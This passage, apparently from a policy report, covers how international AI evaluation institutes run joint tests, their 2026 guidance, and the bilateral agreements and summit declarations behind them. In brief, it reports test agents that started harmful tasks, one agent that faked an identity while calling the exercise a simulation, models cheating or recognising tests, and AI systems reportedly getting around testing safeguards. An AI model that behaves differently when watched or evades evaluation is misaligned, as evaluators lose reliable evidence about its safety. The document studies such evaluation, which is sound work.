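People and two AI models then graded what the agents had done. The larger AI grader disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The AI graders were usually more lenient. For example, some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The human graders failed them for starting, but the AI graders sometimes passed them because they hadn't finished. In Mandarin, however, both AI graders were stricter than the human graders.

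The human graders didn't always agree with each other either. They debated, for instance, whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. If two institutes disagree about 15 of the 156 tasks, their pass rates can differ by almost ten percentage points, even if the model behaves identically. The report also gives two English pass rates for Model A, 57% in the section on Farsi and 60% in the section on French. The testers ran each combination of model and language only once, so small differences between languages mean little.

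### Hacking challenges and the effect of settings

The UK led the other half of the exercise, which tested how much an evaluator's choices affect an agent's score on hacking challenges. The UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on the 40 challenges in Cybench and 79 from another public collection, InterCode. The testers used a version of Cybench prepared by the American centre, which didn't take part. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

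The teams gave the models ten attempts at each challenge and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the scores most. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of the InterCode challenges but only 10.5% of the Cybench challenges, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Open models have improved much since then, as the 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 showed, so these scores are also mainly of historical interest.

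Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, clearly affected only one of the models. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15 on InterCode, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions, but its average score fell by 39%. Model F changed little, perhaps because other settings already limited its randomness. (The report's closing summary reverses the two models, but its detailed results show that Model E declined.) Two institutes using different temperatures could therefore get similar results for Model F but different ones for Model E. In the tests on fraud and leaks, the Korean team found no significant effect of temperature on Model A, so evaluators can't assume that one model's sensitivities apply to another.

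Several other choices mattered less than the teams had expected. Doubling the text a model could process on each challenge, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. When the testers removed one of the programming tools, the agents usually found a simple workaround.

Faults in the tests caused some attempts to fail. In one challenge, the agents were told to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of this mistake. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in about 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Not all of these failures were due to the environment, since the agents could still have solved the challenges in other ways. But an institute that read the transcripts and excluded broken challenges would report a higher score than one that only counted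 successes.

The participants recommended testing the settings on a few typical tasks, setting the token limit high enough that raising it further makes no difference, and checking that every task can be solved.

### The new name and the new coordinator

The members met again in San Diego in early December 2025 and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became coordinator and still held that role in 2026. The new name leaves out "safety", as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) pointed out, and it also leaves out "institutes".

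The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the change as a "re-focus" that reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but did not explain why the group dropped the word "safety". The British and American institutes had removed the word from their names earlier that year, so the old name no longer fitted two of the Network's main members. The Australian, Canadian and Singaporean institutes have kept the word in their names.

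The members' stated purpose also changed, from understanding risks and ways to reduce them in 2024 to measuring and evaluating what advanced AI can do by late 2025. The new purpose fits their joint tests, which were mostly about method. It is also easier to defend in Washington, where NIST linked its international work to efforts to "counter authoritarian influence".

In February 2026 the members published eight points of broad agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state what a test is for, report how uncertain the results are and consider different languages and cultures. They had not agreed on which tests to prioritise with limited resources or how much information to share. The UK promised more detailed guidance later in the year.

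### What the July 2026 guidance recommends

The guidance was ready when the members met in Seoul in July, alongside a major machine learning conference. *Best Practice* (2026), by NAAIMES (the Network's new initials), is for third-party evaluators (organisations that test other people's models). It covers tests graded automatically by software or an AI model, and it assumes the evaluator is using an existing test.

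Evaluators should first decide exactly what they want to measure and why. They should then check that the test measures it, that its difficulty suits the models, and that the models haven't seen the questions in training.

To make scores comparable, the members recommend that evaluators always grade every model in the same way. Evaluators don't always have to use the same prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may lead another to perform below its ability. Whether to standardise the prompts depends on the purpose of the test. Following this advice would not have settled which reading score the three institutes should prefer in 2024, but they would have had to decide the purpose of the test first.

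Evaluators who adjust their prompts should do so on different questions from those they use for the final score, or they may end up with a prompt that works unusually well on those particular questions. The members suggest dividing the questions into three groups: two to five for a first look, 70–80% for adjusting the prompts and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 questions, an evaluator might look closely at four, adjust the prompts on 150 and keep 46 for the result. Each of those 46 would be worth about two percentage points, which is a lot when two models are close. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb and accept that a large set doesn't need so many questions for adjustment.

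They also recommend that evaluators:

- compare an AI grader's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample;
- record the model version, the company running it, the settings and whether safeguards were on;
- keep full logs, not just average scores;
- start with small trial runs and investigate large differences from published scores;
- read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognised that it was being tested.

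Small trial runs and a look at the transcripts would probably have caught the fault behind Singapore's first mathematics score. In the 2025 tests, an agent creating a false identity said that it was only taking part in a simulation. Such an agent might behave differently with a real user.

The guidance doesn't cover tests of safeguards, studies of whether AI helps people do dangerous things, or how to interpret results, and it mostly refers readers elsewhere for agents. Most of what the Network tested in 2025 therefore falls outside its own guidance. An evaluator can use the guidance to produce a more reliable score, but not to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

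The US has strongly influenced this work despite missing both 2025 exercises. The guidance builds on a draft from the American centre, and NIST invited comments on that draft until 31 March 2026.

At the Seoul meeting, members also presented papers on questions they had left open in February. France's INESIA advised evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision a test will inform, and to start with a light test before running a thorough one. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the next guidance will give particular attention to agents, but doesn't mention a new joint test.

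### Who may see what

The Network's members can easily share methods, but test results and access to models are more sensitive. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what these two institutes, the closest to the leading developers, should give to the other members. Sharing could help the members agree on risks, trust each other and avoid duplicating work. But companies might stop cooperating if an institute passed on their secrets, and a leak could help a rival state or a criminal. Test methods can be sensitive too, since a method for bringing out a dangerous ability also shows others how to use that ability.

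Thurnherr proposes that an institute first ask whether sharing would be useful. If so, it should ask whether the information is sensitive or belongs to a company, and whether a leak could speed up AI development or threaten national security. If the answer to both is no, the institute should share it. If either answer is clearly yes, it should keep the information from the Network but might still give it to a trusted ally. Unclear cases need individual decisions. This gives three categories:

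| Category | Examples | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Testing standards and software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute | Share by default |
| "Gray area" | Detailed test methods, early research, forecasts, results shared after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Results shared before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Don't share with the Network for now; perhaps share with individual allies |

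A test result can move from the most restricted category to the middle one on the day the company releases the model. Waiting until then to share the result protects the institute's relationship with the developer, but other governments may learn of a dangerous ability only when the public can already use it. Thurnherr's exception for allies reduces this problem for countries with a close partnership, though Kenya, for instance, might still have to wait.

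Thurnherr also warns that sharing too much could lead all the institutes to do research in the same way. The 2024 mathematics test supports this concern. The institutes noticed the fault because their scores differed. If all three had used Singapore's original software, they would probably have agreed on an incorrect score of about 90%. A shared protocol makes scores easier to compare, but some independent testing is still needed to catch mistakes in the protocol.

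The proposal assumes that the UK and the US both know more than the other members, and Thurnherr accepts that this may not last. By September 2026 the assumption no longer held for Claude Mythos 5.1, which the UK institute couldn't test either.

In its paper for the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute considered what evaluators should publish. It argued that they should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods, but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon, carry out a cyber-attack or get around safeguards. It also argued for keeping some test material private so that developers don't train their models on it.

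In practice, members have mostly shared information that would fall into Thurnherr's first two categories. The Network's joint tests did not require access to unreleased models, and the most sensitive known exchanges have been between pairs of governments, such as when the UK sent the US its early results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharing such material across the Network would be difficult even if every member kept it secret, because one of the ten members, the EU, tests models through a regulator.

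## How the agreements compare with one another and with summit declarations

Governments have made promises on AI safety both in agreements with a single partner and in declarations that many countries endorse, usually at summits. The bilateral agreements vary so much that some are no more precise than the declarations.

### The agreements side by side

In the table, "unknown" means the information isn't public. "Not mentioned" means the public accounts don't cover the subject, though an unpublished text might.

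| Agreement | Date | Signatories | Full text public? | Joint testing | Information sharing | Staff exchange | Money | Legal force | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US | 1 April 2024 | Michelle Donelan, Gina Raimondo | No, summary only | At least one joint test | Yes, within laws and contracts | To be explored | Unknown | Non-binding | Unknown |
| UK–Singapore | 6 November 2024 | Peter Kyle, Josephine Teo | No, summaries only | Joint work on testing frameworks | Yes | Not mentioned | Unknown | Probably non-binding | Unknown |
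| UK–France | 10 July 2025 | Unknown, possibly none | No | Not mentioned | Through workshops | Not mentioned | Unknown | Political commitment | Unknown |
| UK–Canada | 20 May 2024, renewed 13 October 2026 | Unknown; ministers announced both | 2024 statement only | Coordinated evaluations to be explored | Yes, partly through Five Eyes channels | Promised in 2024, to be explored in 2026 | Unknown | Probably non-binding | Unknown |
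| UK–Australia | 25 May 2026 | Kanishka Narayan, Andrew Charlton | No, overview only | Not mentioned | Yes | Possible | Unknown | Probably non-binding | Unknown |
| US–China | September 2026 | Unknown | No joint text, two separate lists of results | Not mentioned | Reports of AI incidents | Not mentioned | Unknown | Political commitment | Unknown |

The public can't learn from any of the six what the work costs or when the governments will review it. The Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) shows that a published memorandum can answer such questions. Australia and Canada must each name the officials in charge within 30 days of the start, and they must write a work plan together within 180 days. Each pays its own costs, and neither has to spend more because of the memorandum. The memorandum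 sets no end date or review date, and either country can leave with six months' written notice. They don't have to publish the work plan.

Australia published that text in March 2026, but less than three months later it published only an overview of its memorandum with Britain. Britain may have preferred this, although it published the full text of the 2025 technology deal, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*. Officials may be more cautious when a whole document is about testing dangerous capabilities, but neither government has given a reason.

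It isn't clear whether Britain and Canada signed anything in 2024. In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), Donelan and her Canadian counterpart, François-Philippe Champagne, "confirmed" a partnership and planned to work towards a memorandum. The Cabinet Office later described this as an agreement "first signed in 2024". Either the ministers signed something they never published, or the later announcement used "signed" loosely. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) dates the partnership's renewal to a visit to London by Evan Solomon, the Canadian AI minister.

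Only the oldest of the six agreements includes a promise to run a joint test. Most of the later partners could already test together through the International Network, and they may also have become more careful about promising work that depends on companies. Every agreement provides for some exchange of information, but the US and China have promised only to warn each other about incidents and hold general discussions.

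### What the summit declarations say about testing

Governments issued a declaration at each of the four main AI summits between 2023 and 2026, and a group of leaders published a separate call in September 2026. The last column covers the US, China, the UK and France, where most of the best-known AI developers are based.

| Text | Date | Signatories | Which of the four signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | All four |
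| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | US, UK, France |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | 61 countries | China, France |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | More than 80 countries | All four |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | 22 leaders at launch | None |

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments said that companies developing frontier AI have a particular responsibility for its safety, including through testing. The governments also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own testing tools and expertise, but they didn't assign anyone a test to carry out. The next day, ten of the countries and the EU, together with leading AI companies, supported a separate plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. China had signed the declaration but wasn't part of this smaller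 group.

Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) lists the countries as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In an attached statement of intent, the signatories considered sharing information about what models can do, creating evaluations together where the law allows, and forming a network of institutes. They launched the International Network six months later. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, also issued a statement in Seoul, in which they planned to define when a model's risks would count as severe.

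The Paris signatories added almost nothing on testing. They praised the work of the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but concentrated on subjects such as access to AI, jobs and energy use. The UK and the US, which had refused to sign in Paris, signed in New Delhi a year later. The New Delhi text was probably easy to accept because it relies on voluntary initiatives, such as a shared collection of testing tools and good practice. It includes no promise to test models jointly.

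Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a more demanding text on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders warned that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. They wanted companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

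The leaders also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models reach certain levels of capability. But the Call is not binding and doesn't define those levels, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It is also unclear who would make the testing mandatory, since the leaders addressed that demand to companies and did not promise to pass laws themselves.

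Britain is not on the list, although the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Norway and Singapore all supported the Call and the UK has an AI safety agreement with each of those countries. The British government doesn't seem hostile to the Call. When the Cabinet Office announced the renewed Canadian partnership three weeks later, it listed the Canadian prime minister's signature among recent steps to improve global AI security.

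### Two partners or dozens

Two governments only need wording that suits them both, while a summit host who wants many signatures has a reason to soften any sentence that might put a government off. The declarations mostly fit this pattern. The 11 signatories in Seoul considered creating evaluations together, while the more than 80 in New Delhi settled for voluntary initiatives. The Call is an exception, since 22 leaders made fairly specific demands in it. But its strictest demand is on companies, so the leaders gave up little by signing.

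Bilateral agreements are usually clearer than summit declarations about who will do the work. Most of the British ones assign it to the two institutes, and Australia and Canada have to name responsible officials. The summit declarations mostly set out what governments or companies in general should do, so no particular official is responsible if nothing happens. The US–China agreement is bilateral but has the same weakness, because neither government has named the people who will run the incident channel.

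Summit declarations are public, and governments don't exchange secrets under them. Two partners can agree on rules for material they want to keep private. Under the Australian Government's memorandum with Canada, each side is expected to treat whatever the other supplies for the joint work as confidential, including comments made in meetings, with exceptions such as information that is already public. Before passing protected material to anyone else, the receiving side will try to give the other reasonable notice. The memorandum covers more information than Australia's memorandum with Singapore, which protects only what a government has marked as confidential.

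The Australian and Canadian governments also coordinate before releasing general information about their joint work. If other partners have similar rules, this could help explain why so little is public about their institutes' joint work. The memorandum does not authorise the exchange of classified information, but the two countries could still share classified findings through Five Eyes channels. The signatories of an 80-country declaration are unlikely to have a similar channel.

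That privacy disadvantages countries outside the agreement. None of the six agreements in the table includes a country in Africa or Latin America, though Kenya helped write the Network's tests and supported the September Call. An institute usually chooses partners with skilled staff, computing power or useful access to companies. A country without any of these may have to learn about a dangerous model from the news. The Call addresses this problem by asking that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

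Summits can include far more countries than bilateral agreements, but they can also leave out the ones whose cooperation matters most. China signed neither the Seoul Declaration nor the wider ministerial statement, and none of the four countries that are home to most of the best-known developers endorsed the Call at its launch. Kenya's support broadens the Call's base but doesn't give any evaluator access to an American or Chinese model.

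### Are bilateral agreements more concrete?

Supporters of bilateral agreements often argue that such agreements are more concrete than summit declarations. The UK–US memorandum of 2024 supports this claim, because outsiders can check its promise of a joint test against what the institutes publish. Governments at Bletchley made few promises that were as easy to check, one of which was to hold another summit in 2024.

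The UK–France commitment of 2025 hardly supports the claim, since a single meeting might satisfy the UK government's promise of "further technical workshops". Both governments had signed the Seoul Declaration 14 months earlier, and its attached statement was more specific about what they might do together, including creating evaluations.

The other agreements fall in between. Singapore and Britain planned an identifiable product, testing frameworks, but with no known deadline. Britain and Canada have promised regular exchanges but will only explore coordinated evaluations. The US and China have a clear purpose for their channel but haven't said what counts as an incident.

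The International Network, a group of ten, produced some of the most concrete guidance so far. Its July 2026 advice on dividing up test questions is more detailed than any public account of the six bilateral agreements. Technical staff with a particular task prepared the advice, whereas ministers and diplomats negotiate most memorandums and declarations. How concrete a text is therefore seems to depend less on the number of countries than on who writes it and whether they already know what they want to do.

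### Stepping stones or clubs

Some specialists hope that small agreements will lead to wider rules. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that cooperation among allied institutes could grow into an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The institutes would first run evaluations and develop their network. Governments would then use the summits to agree on rules for developing AI safely. The agency would then begin to monitor compliance and eventually try out inspections of data centres.

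Belfield expects each step to create pressure for the next. For example, if Britain and the US both require a certain test and a company avoids it by moving to Canada, all three governments have a reason to agree on common rules. The bilateral texts offer some support for this view. The UK government's summary commits Britain and the US to building similar partnerships with other countries, and the memorandum between Britain and Australia supports the Network. Myuhng-Joo Kim of the South Korean institute said his agreement with Canada was "laying the groundwork for internationally interoperable safety standards", as quoted in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). Kim helped make the agreement, so his statement is better evidence of his aims than of the agreement's effects.

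The main reply is that progress has stalled between the second and third steps. The institutes have run evaluations and formed a network, but governments added little on testing at the Paris and New Delhi summits, and they haven't agreed on common safeguards for an agency to monitor. Britain and the US also avoid requiring companies to submit to tests, which removes much of the pressure in the example. Belfield warned that building such institutions could take years or decades, as the international rules on nuclear energy did, so two slow years don't refute the argument, though they provide little support for it.

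The opposite worry is that small agreements divide the world into clubs, each with its own rules. Fort gives a reason to take this seriously in a comparison of three groups that could develop AI safety standards with the institutes' help:

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
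| The US and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A globally inclusive group | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work |

Fort rates the group of Seoul signatories low on legitimacy because a standard needs the trust and support of all the relevant countries, including those with different values. The rating applies to groups of countries, but the problem should be worse for a pair. Two institutes can quickly agree on a test, but other governments have no particular reason to accept it. If several pairs do this separately, a developer may face several versions of the same test, and most countries will have had no say in any of them.

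Fort argues that the groups can work side by side on different problems, with the institutes taking part in each to keep the results consistent. The US–China incident channel announced two years later resembles one of Fort's examples, and Singapore works with Britain, the EU and Australia separately while also testing within the Network. But this arrangement depends on the same institutes being active in several groups. The American centre missed both of the Network's joint tests in 2025, and China isn't a member, so neither country's institute is well placed to connect the US–China talks with the Network's work.

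A more obvious group is forming around the technology itself. In November 2026 members of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of technology for AI, signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology from theft and "hostile actors". The National reported that Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK attended. The declaration is about supply chains and doesn't replace the agreements on testing. Still, several of Britain's and Singapore's partners on AI safety, including Canada, France and Germany, aren't among the attendees The National listed.

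Belfield's plan would eventually create a club too, because countries without approved AI regulation could not import the most advanced chips. But any country could qualify by regulating its developers and accepting international checks. The public accounts of the existing bilateral agreements contain no comparable entry rule, so a country that wants the same cooperation has to persuade a government to sign with it.

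## Whether the partnerships change safety practice

Two institutes can sign a memorandum and meet every month without changing how companies build and release models. Judging a partnership's effect requires knowing what evaluators or developers did differently because of it, but governments have published far more about what they signed. Britain has a similar gap domestically. In *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, Horton (2026) reports that the institute, an independent research body, warned that the government still lacks ways to measure whether its oversight of AI works.

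### What would count as evidence

The table ranks five kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, with the best public example of each.

| Evidence | Best public example | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings held | The UK–France technical workshops | No published results |
| Shared tools and methods | British software in the 2024 joint tests; the Network's July 2026 guidance | Evaluators can share methods without any company changing its practice |
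| A weakness that a developer fixed | The 2025 repairs by OpenAI and Anthropic | The companies' own agreements with the institutes may explain them |
| A release delayed or altered | None that anyone has publicly traced to a partnership | Private influence is possible |
| A rule or standard adopted | None that binds a company | Several partners plan common standards |

The ranking roughly follows how much people give up to make each change. Officials can hold a meeting and change nothing afterwards, but a company that postpones a release loses money and perhaps customers. Changes with stronger evidence aren't necessarily more valuable, though. The Alignment Project's research grants rank low because they have no publicly known effect on any company yet, but one good method for finding rare failures could still matter more than a dozen repairs.

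Companies restricted several models in 2026. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview on its own judgement and switched off two later models after the US government imposed export controls. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected customers at the US government's request. By contrast, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 after the joint British and American assessment. The clearest effects on releases therefore came from a company's own decision or from pressure by one government, and none required a foreign partner.

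### Who deserves the credit for a repair?

British ministers tend to credit companies and allies together. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that collaboration with industry and international allies had "improved AI model security", according to Westminster Brief. Following one fix from beginning to end helps separate the two influences.

The flaws that the American centre (CAISI) found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 are a good test case because OpenAI described both the discovery and the repair. The UK–US memorandum deserves credit for the repair only if it helped bring a joint team together, that team found the flaws, and OpenAI made the repair because of what the team found. For each step, one can ask whether it would have happened if the institutes had only had their separate agreements with OpenAI.

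**From memorandum to joint team.** CAISI's predecessor had its own agreement with OpenAI from August 2024, so CAISI didn't need Britain's help to get access. The British institute (AISI) was working on OpenAI's biological safeguards instead. The memorandum between the institutes may have helped them divide the work, since a small American staff could concentrate on OpenAI's agent if it knew the British were covering biology. But with $10 million a year, CAISI would have had to choose a few subjects anyway, and no public document shows that the institutes agreed on this division.

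British help would have mattered here if CAISI had used an unpublished British technique, or if someone at AISI had questioned CAISI's initial view that the product's other protections made the flaws harmless. The published accounts don't mention either kind of help, but it remains possible, because NIST describes the work as done in partnership with AISI.

OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. They could have let an attacker take over customers' sessions, so the company had strong reason to act quickly, whoever reported them. Without CAISI, OpenAI's own staff or an outside researcher might have found the flaws later, perhaps after a criminal had. CAISI's testing therefore probably led to an earlier repair, but on the public evidence the memorandum deserves little credit for it.

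Britain's AISI could likewise serve both of its stated purposes without a second government. These were to inform governments about AI's risks and "to help leading developers strengthen the security of their systems", as quoted in Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

Later accounts have also exaggerated the repairs. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an August 2026 article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), claims that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities before GPT-5's release and that all were repaired in time. OpenAI says that not all of AISI's reports led to changes in the product, and that the work continued through the release.

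A joint contribution is more plausible for Anthropic's classifiers, because both institutes attacked the same defence and could have exchanged ideas. This is the most promising case for the memorandum, but it has one of the least detailed public records, since Anthropic didn't say which institute found which weakness.

In June 2024 AISI shared its results on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the American institute, which had no agreement with Anthropic until August. This is the clearest example of something that developer agreements alone could not have done, since the Americans would probably not have seen those results without an arrangement between the two institutes. Nobody has reported that the exchange led to a change in the model.

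The institutes could make attribution much easier by adding a note to each repair that names the institute that found the weakness and mentions any help from its partner, without explaining how the attack worked. Software companies often do something similar, naming the person who found a flaw once it has been repaired.

### The access dispute as a test

In 2026 the White House asked two American developers to withhold new models from AISI and then, according to the Telegraph, reversed the request. This is a rare chance to see which parts of the cooperation depended on one government's attitude.

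RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes access by governments, by independent evaluators who test a model's safety, and by cybersecurity researchers who use models for defence. AISI is hard to place because it does an evaluator's work but is part of a foreign government. Anyone who sees it mainly as an evaluator will regard an American review that shuts it out as a loss of safety testing. An American security official may regard the same review as an ordinary decision about which foreign state gets to see sensitive technology, and when.

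Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, the time between Politico's report of the request on 24 September and the Telegraph's report of the reversal on 11 October. The request was made before Politico reported it, so the interruption may have lasted longer. Claude Mythos 5.1 had launched without AISI testing, 40 days before the reported reversal. Access returned too late for AISI to find faults before that launch.

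Work that needed no American permission could continue. AISI's software remained free to download, Britain kept coordinating the International Network, and it renewed its partnership with Canada two days after the Telegraph's report. It is less clear whether the British and American testers kept working together. They published the Kimi K3 assessment in July, before the reported request, so it doesn't show that joint work survived the dispute. No joint report has appeared since, but that doesn't mean the work stopped, because the two institutes had published only three joint assessments without other partners in more than two years.

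The dispute shows that the memorandum didn't protect British access from a White House decision, but this is a weak criticism because its published summary contains no promise of access to models. AISI's agreements with companies didn't guarantee access either. CEPA lists Anthropic among the developers that had reached agreements with AISI, but AISI still had no access to Mythos 5.1. A government that wanted more secure access would therefore gain little by replacing memorandums with more such voluntary agreements with companies.

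Years of cooperation under the memorandum may also have helped bring about the reversal. Narayan credited conversations between the two sides, which are easier for officials who already know each other. But Britain and the US's close intelligence ties or their trade negotiations could also explain it, and the American government gave no public reason. It isn't public whether CAISI sent London its own findings on new models during the interruption, which would be the best test of the memorandum.

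### What independent assessments have found

The most thorough parliamentary assessment is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee calls AISI's work "invaluable" but warns against relying on voluntary cooperation. A developer can refuse to hand over an unreleased model, keep quiet about an incident, or do nothing when it disagrees with AISI about a model's safety.

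The last of these matters most for safety practice. If AISI concludes that a model's safeguards are too weak and the developer disagrees, AISI can explain its evidence, but the developer decides. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no statutory powers to obtain models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no compulsory incident reporting and no powers to halt deployment. It mainly examined domestic measures and did not set out to measure the effect of each memorandum. Still, its findings limit what one can expect from a memorandum, since a foreign partner can't give an institute a power that neither of them has.

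The Ada Lovelace Institute reached a similar view in July 2026. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the institute found AISI had built world-class technical capacity but still depended on companies and was disconnected from regulatory action. The institute recommended a separate regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it identified harm. CEPA's article defending AISI quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's praise for "world-leading work" but leaves out the criticism.

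For an earlier study, Ada Lovelace Institute researchers reviewed the literature and spoke to developers, testing companies, academic laboratories and civil society groups. They concluded that evaluations are useful but can't by themselves establish that a product is safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. If they are right, even a well-run joint test has a limited effect unless someone uses the result in a decision.

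Researchers at the Oxford Martin School studied Britain's dependence on other countries rather than AISI's influence. They estimated that the UK hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1% (*Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). They presented this to MPs in July, a day before the House of Commons science committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies". The White House request became public 11 weeks later. The researchers want Britain to develop advanced models with Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, which would be far more expensive than agreeing to share test methods.

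Auditors have provided little evidence so far. The recent work listed on the *Science and innovation* page of Britain's National Audit Office includes a financial audit of the science department's accounts but no study of AISI. A financial audit checks whether accounts are accurate. Parliament would need a value-for-money study to learn what AISI's budget has bought, and auditors have produced such studies on subjects such as innovation in transport. The department's annual report credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, but this is the government's own count and doesn't show whether the vulnerabilities were fixed.

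Academic work has mostly described the institutes or proposed rules for them. Araujo and colleagues compared their mandates and functions, and Thurnherr considered which information they should share. No published study appears to compare how companies behave with and without a partnership between governments. Such a study would be difficult because there are few frontier models and the companies choose which institutes may test them. Researchers could compare how quickly developers repair flaws found by one institute and by two together, but only the companies and institutes have the dates they would need.

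### How far Inspect has spread

Inspect, AISI's open testing software, lets evaluators set up tests with many steps, run them on different models, score the results and keep a full log. When AISI released it in spring 2024, Ian Hogarth hoped it could be "a building block for AI Safety Institutes", according to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*.

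Two official documents show governments outside Britain using Inspect. The American institute ran some of its 2024 tests of o1 on Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports that in its early 2025 exercise, the UK used Inspect to run hacking tests, and other members used it to study the model's attempts step by step. Australia, Singapore, the European Commission and the US were among those that contributed input and analysis to the exercise, although an Australian government list of participants doesn't include the US.

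Later claims are broader but less specific. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that other government institutions have adopted Inspect and its tools for isolating a model during a test, but doesn't name them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several national institutes use Inspect. None of these sources gives the number of governments using Inspect, or distinguishes institutes that run all their tests on it from those that have tried it once.

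The evidence is better for organisations outside government. Apollo Research, a testing company, tried Inspect for three months, gave up its own system and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR, an American research organisation, built its testing platform on Inspect too. More than 240 people have contributed to the main software, and a companion collection contains over 200 ready-made tests. These numbers show that Inspect is popular with specialists, but they don't measure how many governments use it, because a contributor may be a student or a company engineer.

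Apollo and METR adopted the free software without a memorandum, and an interested government could too, which also makes it harder to credit the partnerships. A partnership could still provide help that doesn't come with the software, such as installation advice and staff training. AISI's Engineering Playbook, published in 2026, records some of this practical knowledge. It explains how to contain untrusted code, manage connections to developers' models, give researchers a place to work and run very large open models, all of which a new institute would otherwise have to work out alone.

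If Germany's and Australia's new institutes both adopt Inspect, the reason could be the quality of the software or their ties with Britain, and interviews with their staff could show which mattered more. Singapore, an early partner, has its own testing software and used it to run its part of the Network's 2025 tests, so a memorandum with Britain doesn't oblige a partner to switch to Inspect.

Institutes that share software don't necessarily run the same tests, as the Network's differing scores for the same model showed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected to the lack of standardisation between the British and American tests, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. A shared approach to evaluation was one of the main aims of the 2024 memorandum, so the objection is fairly direct evidence that the institutes hadn't achieved it. Thurnherr warns that a strategy or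 research agenda becomes harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it. Shared software could become harder to correct in the same way.

Other governments have copied AISI as an institution more visibly than they have copied its software. The Indian Express reported that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, met Australian leaders in 2025 and that Australia opened its own institute the next year. Olivia Shen, an Australian researcher who helped organise the visit, described AISI as a template. Britain and Australia signed their memorandum only in May 2026, so at least some of this influence came before the formal partnership.

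### The sceptics' case

Many sceptics point to AISI's lack of powers. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that AISI doesn't remove the need for regulation, because AISI can advise developers to reduce a risk but can't compel them to. The best evidence for this view is that there is no publicly known case of AISI's findings stopping a release.

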